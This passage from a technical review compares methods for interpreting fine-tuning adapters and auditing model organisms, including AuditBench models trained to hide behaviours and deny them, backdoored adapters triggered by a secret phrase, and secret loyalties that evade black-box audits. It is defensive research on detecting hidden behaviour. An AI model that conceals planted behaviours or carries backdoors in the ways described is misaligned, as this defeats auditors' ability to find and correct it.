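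Nominal dictionary sizes can mislead because many latents may be dead, meaning inactive for 10 million tokens. For the model that learned to like cats, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents were dead, compared with 8% for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder of the same size.

Each method should get the same number of trial settings for tuning, judged on adapters that aren't in the final test. The settings themselves can differ between methods. Jiralerspong and Bricken used identical settings for two similar crosscoders, which seems reasonable. Kumar used the same L1 coefficient for whole activations and for the much smaller activation differences, which can produce very different sparsity in the two cases. Minder and colleagues instead adjusted each of their crosscoders to average 100 active latents.

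Tuning may matter a lot for crosscoders. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tested Dedicated Feature Crosscoders with a range of settings on a model that had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. A single latent reserved for the fine-tuned model was enough to produce the maximum steering effect. Someone who tried only one setting might have concluded that the method didn't work.

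The same language model should label both sets of latents, with the same prompt and number of passages. Its input should not reveal which method produced each latent.

Results are best reported as curves over dictionary size, training tokens, the total number of active latents and the number inspected. The choice of budget hardly matters if one method is ahead throughout, but if the curves cross, the better method depends on the auditor's budget.

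### Why the usual scores don't compare

Reconstruction error isn't directly comparable between a crosscoder and an adapter autoencoder, because their inputs differ. At layer 18 of Kumar's LoRA model, the activation difference between the base and adapted models was 0.9% of the activation variance. A crosscoder could therefore explain over 99% of the variance by reconstructing the base model perfectly and reusing that reconstruction for the adapted model, without describing anything the adapter did. An adapter autoencoder that ignored the adapter would explain none of the variance in its input.

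The adapter autoencoder's error also depends on the arbitrary scale of the adapter activations. Multiplying each activation by the length of its column of B before training fixes the scale, but doesn't make the error comparable with a crosscoder's.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better account of behaviour. The difference-trained autoencoder of Dumas and colleagues explained 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model, but restored more of the difference in behaviour. In Kassem and colleagues' cake-baking model, a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents explained 77.7% of the variance and Delta-Crosscoder 72.7%, but only Delta-Crosscoder produced a latent that passed their tests. When Hu, Ward and colleagues removed a part of their training loss that checks how the remaining layers respond to the reconstructed hidden states,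 the reconstruction error stayed very low, but the output moved further from the reasoning model's.

The share of latents with one clear meaning (the monosemanticity rate) isn't comparable either. It tends to rise when fewer latents are active, and it depends on how the researcher picks the passages. Labels for Hu, Ward and colleagues' latents predicted activation with 82% to 84% accuracy on the passages that activated them most strongly, but 69% to 73% on passages drawn evenly from all those that activated them. A latent with a clear meaning may also be of little use to an auditor. About 48% of these latents responded to punctuation, common words and other general features of language, and only 9% seemed directly related to reasoning.

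### Outcomes that favour neither method

#### Share of the behavioural gap restored

One can put each method's description of the change back into the model and measure how close the output comes to the adapted model's:

share restored = 1 − KL(adapted, restored) / KL(adapted, starting point)

This measure is neutral only if both methods start from the same KL divergence. Suppose the divergence between the adapted and base models is 1.0, and turning off only the adapters on layers 1 to 32 gives a divergence of 0.4 from the adapted model. A crosscoder at layer 32 supplies the missing change and reduces the divergence from 0.4 to 0.16, which restores 60%. The adapter autoencoder reconstructs the activations at all 64 layers and reduces the divergence from 1.0 to 0.3, which restores 70%.

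The autoencoder's apparent advantage is based on unmatched tests, because the crosscoder's test left the later adapters unchanged while the autoencoder had to reconstruct them too. A matched test would use the autoencoder's reconstruction only in layers 1 to 32. If that reduced the 0.4 to 0.2, the autoencoder would restore 50% and do worse than the crosscoder.

The autoencoder encodes all 448 activations together, so testing it takes two runs over each text. The first run records the activations, and the second replaces them with their reconstructions.

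The result also depends on which tokens are measured. Minder and colleagues' crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over whole replies but 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. A reasoning adapter changes replies that run to thousands of tokens, so early tokens alone would be a poor test.

A simple baseline that needs no dictionary is also useful. Minder and colleagues copied the chat model's hidden state into the base model only at the markers that separate conversation turns. This worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of their selected latents.

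#### Behaviour removed by ablation

A second test removes the top n latents from each method and measures how much of the trained behaviour disappears, along with any damage to other abilities. Removing random sets of n latents shows how much damage to expect from any removal of that size.

With a crosscoder, the fair counterpart to removing part of an adapter is to subtract only the gap between a latent's fine-tuned and base decoders, scaled by the latent's activation. For example, if a latent has an activation of 2, a base decoder of (3, 0) and a fine-tuned decoder of (3, 1), this removes (0, 2), which is what fine-tuning added. Subtracting the latent's whole contribution to the fine-tuned model would remove (6, 2), most of which is also in the base model.

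The result should be a curve over n, because some behaviours depend on many latents. Hu, Ward and colleagues traced their model's hesitation, such as writing "wait", to about 5,600 latents, or 2.5% of the total. Removing them all more than halved the length of the model's answers, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. A test of only three latents might have found almost no effect. Choosing the behaviour in advance also helps, because the same ablation can have a large effect on answer length and little effect on accuracy.

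#### Naming the training objective

In the third test, a language model receives the labels, top passages and steered answers for the same number of latents from each method, and has to describe what the fine-tuning was for. This is closest to what an auditor needs. The reasoning adapter is a poor subject for this test because mathematical text makes the adapter's purpose easy to guess. Dumas and colleagues point out more generally that methods are hard to compare objectively without knowing the right answer, and recommend model organisms with known changes.

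### Delta-Crosscoder's published comparisons

Delta-Crosscoder found a working latent in all ten of Kassem and colleagues' model organisms. The next best method, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' crosscoder with designated shared latents, did so in six.

The two methods gave different results on only four organisms, all of them Llama models and three of them with emergent misalignment. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents failed on all five Llama organisms and, according to the list in the results, succeeded on all five Qwen and Gemma ones. The ten organisms are therefore far from ten independent tests. Even if they were independent, four disagreements in the same direction would give a two-sided p-value of 0.125. The pattern could mean that Delta-Crosscoder works better on Llama models, or just that the baselines' settings were poorly suited to them.

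Kassem and colleagues chose Delta-Crosscoder's loss weight and fraction of shared latents after trying alternatives. They report BatchTopK results at two sparsity levels. They don't say whether they also trained the baselines on the contrastive texts. If the methods were tuned unequally or trained on different texts, the comparison favours Delta-Crosscoder.

The paper also lists five organisms on which the BatchTopK crosscoder baseline with 200 active latents succeeds, but later gives the total as four. The lower figure favours Delta-Crosscoder, though correcting it wouldn't change the ranking.

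Counting misses as false positives also biases the comparison against the baselines, because it makes them appear to have produced false findings in 40% to 60% of cases. Delta-Crosscoder produced some false leads too, since in most organisms only the highest-ranked of the three latents inspected had a systematic effect.

#### Against the Activation Difference Lens

Kassem and colleagues also compared Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, using the lens's five-point grading scale. They gave GPT-5.2 two steered answers and the five passages that most activated the recovered latent, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning without questioning the fine-tuned model. They used published scores for the lens. The two methods scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false facts, both got full marks on the taboo word game, and the lens did better on subliminal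 learning.

The choices behind this comparison lean in both directions:

| Choice | Leans towards |
|---|---|
| The lens's scores are the best reported for each task | The lens |
| The lens's agent could question the models | The lens |
| Delta-Crosscoder normally trains on the fine-tuning data, which the lens doesn't use | Delta-Crosscoder |
| The passages came from a latent already identified as relevant | Delta-Crosscoder |
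| GPT-5.2 interpreted Delta-Crosscoder's results, and the older GPT-5 the lens's | Probably Delta-Crosscoder |

Kassem and colleagues present the first two choices as reasons to trust their result, and they are right that both help the lens. But they didn't need to compare a static method with an interactive one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* includes a lens agent that could not send prompts, which would have been a closer match.

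The choice of latent may matter most in the other direction. An auditor who didn't know the behaviour would have to consider three latents, two of which would be false leads in most organisms. The agent using the lens had to work from everything the lens produced.

The tie on the taboo game is weak evidence for either method, because those models reveal that they are playing a game, and black-box agents do well on them too. Kassem and colleagues also describe Delta-Crosscoder as needing less analysis. That is true after training, when the analysis involves only a few latents and no questioning. But Delta-Crosscoder first has to train on 200 million tokens, 4,000 times as many as the lens uses, and the extra training produced no clear improvement on these four tasks.

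## Scoring against known answers and black-box baselines

Interpretations are much easier to judge when researchers already know what the adapter does. With a model organism, they chose the behaviour themselves, so they can measure how much of it a method recovers and how much of the method's output is false. They can also check whether an auditor would have learned the same thing just by talking to the model.

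### Grading an answer

The known answer needs checking first, because training can fail, and a method can then lose marks for not finding a behaviour that the model never learned. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screens model organisms with two tests fixed in advance. An organism must show its behaviour on more than 50% of the prompts meant to trigger it, and its rate must exceed that of ordinary Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the bottom of the 95% confidence interval. An organism that scored 60% would fail if Qwen scored 45%.

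Methods that learn from other adapters also need to be tested on new ones. A new seed for a familiar behaviour is a weak test, a new behaviour is a stronger one, and a new behaviour with a new training recipe is stronger still. On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues' reporting adapters were accurate far more often on new behaviours of familiar kinds than on the AuditBench models.

The grader is usually another language model, which compares the method's description with the true one. It needs a rubric that scores each part of the answer separately. For example, one AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. A rubric could give one mark for the uncritical feedback and another for who receives it, so "the model flatters people" would earn half marks at most. Swadha and colleagues' instruction coverage extends this idea to whole documents.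 ceselder found that loose paraphrases of the true answer inflated scores.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) uses a script instead of a language-model grader. The script checks a form in which the method must state what the fine-tuned model replaces, inserts or removes, where it does so, and what the new text is. This is more reliable, but it only works for behaviours that fit on a form.

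Suppose an adapter has two planted behaviours and a method makes five claims about it, one of which correctly identifies a planted behaviour. The method's recall is 1/2 (one of two behaviours found) and its precision is 1/5 (one of five claims correct). Making more claims can easily raise recall, so a paper should report both. Clean adapters, which have no planted behaviour, are also useful because any hidden behaviour reported for them is a false alarm.

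### Results on AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained transcript models on 3,000 chats that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats, and document models on 40,000 invented documents about a model that has the behaviour.

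At that stage, document models admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and transcript models on about 9%. The team therefore trained a second adapter to stop each model confessing, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers with the confessions edited out or KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them make 56 models. Each model's final update is the sum of its two adapters, so a complete interpretation would mention the concealment as well as the behaviour.

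An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
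| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply for it. User sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion has it continue raw text with no chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent gets all the results. The improvement therefore comes mostly from using the tools well. When the agent had to write its own text-completion prompts, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its runs.

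Scaffolded text completion reached 87% and 83% on the two groups of document models. Its overall score implies an average of only about 31% on transcript models. This makes sense because document models learned by predicting text about their own behaviour, and text completion has them produce similar text.

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On document models with SFT concealment, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript models with SFT concealment, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the KTO models, the tools did 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone.

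One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Chat alone identified this in 1 of 16 runs, and the sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 by showing latents for AI governance. Activation oracles reached 14, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools reached 15. The team had tuned its tools on 12 models, including this one, so the test is not entirely independent. For the model that praises Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

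These results are a poor guide to adapter-specific methods, because none of the five white-box tools examined the adapter's weights or compared the model with its base. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two methods that do compare the model with its base. One keeps only the strongest singular direction of each weight difference. It did much better than earlier methods on document models but hardly improved on the baseline for transcript models. The other doesn't use the weights directly. It exaggerates the differences between the two models' next-token scores as it generates text, and it performed about as well as the first.

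The 58% for scaffolded text completion is close to the 59% the agent reached with Shenoy and colleagues' reporting adapter. But the two figures may not be directly comparable, because the AuditBench team retrained its KTO models after finding a bug. The scores for LoRAcles are even less comparable, since they come from direct answers rather than an agent's investigation.

#### What ten guesses are worth

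AuditBench measures recall and allows the agent ten guesses per model, which is generous. Someone who had seen the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them without looking at any model and succeed on 71% of the benchmark, more than any tool in the table. The agent didn't have the list, but flattery and deferring to the user are obvious guesses. Grading the ten guesses about each model against the other models' behaviours would give an estimate of the chance level without new investigations. The agent also knows from its instructions that a behaviour has been planted, so the benchmark can't show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

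The list of known answers can also be incomplete. The bug in the KTO data put a user's message in place of the model's reply in about 11% of training pairs. Some models therefore learned to answer themselves in the user's voice, and did so in 20% of the investigation transcripts the team checked. An auditor who reported this behavior would have been right, but the grader would have marked it wrong. So a claim that doesn't match the known answer has to be tested on the model before anyone calls it invented.

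### Testing each claim on new prompts

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts and had two methods propose differences between the models. They then tested each difference on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a language model that wasn't told which model wrote which reply judged whether the first reply showed the claimed behaviour more, the second did, or neither showed it more.

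Let J be 1 if the verdict agrees with the claim, −1 if it points to the other model, and 0 if it is neither. Over n prompts,

frequency = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0)

For example, suppose there are ten new prompts and two claims about an adapted model:

| Claim | Adapted model shows it more | Base model shows it more | Neither | Frequency | Accuracy |
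|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives reckless advice | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2/10 = 20% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Writes shorter replies | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10/10 = 100% | 6/10 = 60% |

An older measure subtracts the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones and divides by n. It gives both claims 0.2, although the first describes a rare and consistent difference and the second is not much better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing which model is which.

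One of the methods has a language model list the differences between each pair of replies, group similar ones and summarise each group. The other passes the replies through a separate Llama model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's replies. The two methods did about equally well, but because both use only text from the models under study, this doesn't show how a language model would compare with a crosscoder or any other method that uses the fine-tuned model's own activations.

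Kempf and colleagues tried both on a Qwen model with emergent misalignment from risky financial advice. Some of the claims were:

| Claim about the fine-tuned model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Gives much shorter replies | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gives potentially harmful advice, often too confidently | Sparse autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% |
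| Uses more connecting words when encouraging harm | Sparse autoencoder | 91.1% | 9.0% |

A frequency of 3.4% is 17 of the 500 prompts. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%, but the claim is clearly better than chance. It is the most important claim for an auditor, but ranking by frequency would have put it near the bottom. The language-model method generally described behaviour in broader terms, while the autoencoder method picked out words and formatting.

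Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. The model does this when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to trigger it. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 replies to each of those 57 prompts from both models. The assumption appeared in under 7% of each model's replies, with no significant difference. The methods did report real side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive replies. Accuracy and frequency scores cover only the claims a method makes, so the miss could be detected only because the planted behaviour was already known.

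### Equal access

A baseline should have the same information as the method it is compared with, so that the method doesn't get credit for information that would have helped any method. If the baseline has more information, the paper should call it an upper bound.

| What the method uses | What the baseline should get |
|---|---|
| The adapter's weights | Both models to run, with their token probabilities |
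| The fine-tuning data | A sample of the data for a language model to summarise |
| The trigger | Prompts that contain the trigger |
| Other adapters with known behaviours | The same adapters and descriptions, for a classifier or a search for the closest match |

The baseline in the second row is hard to beat because a language model that reads some of the training documents can usually tell immediately what they are about. A crosscoder trained on those documents has to reveal something more. The last row applies to reporting adapters, which learn from hundreds of labelled models that ordinary auditing tools never use. In Goel and colleagues' tests, however, the baseline had the advantage, because its 20 questions included the trigger and the reporting adapter didn't have it. The baseline's result is therefore an upper bound.

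The protocol in *MechAudit-40* (2026) similarly gives every baseline the same data splits and whatever information its published interface permits. It labels any variant that relies on privileged information as non-deployable and keeps it separate from the main method.

Hints given to an auditor also count as access. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), fixed black-box techniques never found a model's loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured. Auditors who knew only what activated the loyalty still failed to find it.

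*Pando* (2026) gives the theoretical reason for matching access across methods. A white-box signal can improve predictions of a model's answers only if it contains information missing from the questions and replies the auditor already has, and from any explanation the model gave. If prompting already reveals the rule, the white-box method can add nothing. *Pando* therefore gives every method the same transcript and explanation, and varies whether the explanations are true, misleading or absent.

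#### When running the adapter works better

Bulut's experiment shows how much a matched baseline can change the conclusion. It used 48 adapters that make Gemma 3 270M write code contacting the wrong web address when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and 48 clean adapters. GPT-6 Astra judged each adapter from a one-page summary of its weight changes and, separately, from a list of tokens that the adapter made at least twice as likely on six ordinary coding tasks. Producing that list takes only 12 forward passes and doesn't use the secret phrase.

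| Evidence | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weight summary, read by GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Output comparison, read by GPT-6 Astra | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Output comparison, read by a one-line script | 25 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The output comparison uses token probabilities, so it isn't strictly black-box, but anyone with the weights can compute them. The zero is partly due to the summary's design. Half of the summary describes changes to the last layer's MLP, and that half was empty because these adapters changed only attention matrices. With fully fine-tuned models, GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoors from the weights and 46 of 47 from the outputs, a difference that could be due to chance.

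The language model that interprets the evidence also needs a baseline. On the full fine-tunes, a short rule-based script given the same weight summaries had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra. This difference wasn't statistically significant either. Without the script for comparison, one might have credited the result to the language model's understanding of weights.

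### Are the organisms too easy?

A narrow organism has a clear right answer, but its training may also leave unusually obvious traces. AuditBench lists this as a limitation of its own models, and the traces Minder and colleagues found faded when they mixed unrelated data into the training. Success also varies with the training method. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51% of runs with the easiest AuditBench group (document models with SFT concealment) and 22% with the hardest (transcript models with KTO). A method tested only on document models could therefore look far better than it would on other models.

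Model organisms can also be unrealistically hard to audit. AuditBench models are trained to deny their behaviour, probably unlike an ordinary downloaded adapter. If asking an AuditBench model about its behaviour fails, that therefore doesn't mean asking is useless in general.

*How to train your model organism* reports that measures of an organism's realism correlate with how auditable it is, but doesn't show causation. It recommends training on preferences between answers instead of by imitation, then blending the trained weights with the base model's, and it advises against mixing in chat data. Mixing in data can therefore make a test harder without necessarily making the organism more realistic.

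A harder test set would include adapters trained on narrow data and on several mixtures, some with more than one behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues made adapters like this for training. In one group, a quarter of the examples showed a harmful behaviour, half showed two harmless distractions and the rest were ordinary. A grader could check whether a method finds the harmful behaviour or stops at the most conspicuous one.

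The set would also need clean adapters trained on the same subjects and vocabulary. Bulut trained hundreds of clean models on the web addresses used in the backdoor, but only 2 of 736 weight summaries listed the telltale word. The control therefore hardly tested whether GPT-6 Astra could tell a harmless use of the word from a backdoor. Checking whether the misleading evidence appears in the method's input would catch this problem in other controls.

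Finally, it would include adapters that people use. These are messier than organisms, and their labels can't serve as known answers. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found that two of the four public adapters it checked for one version of Mistral 7B listed a different version as their base. It also tested four adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, including one for maths, and none improved the model's score on grade-school maths problems. Where the training data is public, it can supply part of the answer. Otherwise, researchers can turn the interpretation into predictions and measure their accuracy and frequency on new prompts.

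### A checklist for readers

These questions apply to any paper that claims to interpret an adapter:

1. Does the paper say whether it is explaining the training data, the trigger, the responsible parts or the mechanism, and does its evidence match?
2. Does the adapter measurably change what the model writes?
3. If the rank is above 1, would the result be the same for another A and B with the same product?
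4. What score do random directions get, allowing for the number of candidates the researchers searched?
5. What happens with another task's adapter, swapped in everywhere the method uses one?
6. Do the labels predict activations on new passages, including near misses?
7. Does removing the component change the behaviour more than removing random components of the same size?
8. Does the finding recur when the researchers retrain the adapter, and when they retrain the dictionary?
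9. Did they tune the method on different adapters from the ones in the final test, and fix the criteria for success beforehand?
10. How many guesses did the method get, and could an auditor without the answer have picked out the right one?
11. How many of its claims were false, and what did it report about clean adapters?
12. How well does a language model do by questioning the adapted model, comparing its outputs with the base model's, or reading the training data if the method had it?
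13. Does the method work on adapters trained in more than one way, including some that nobody built as a test?
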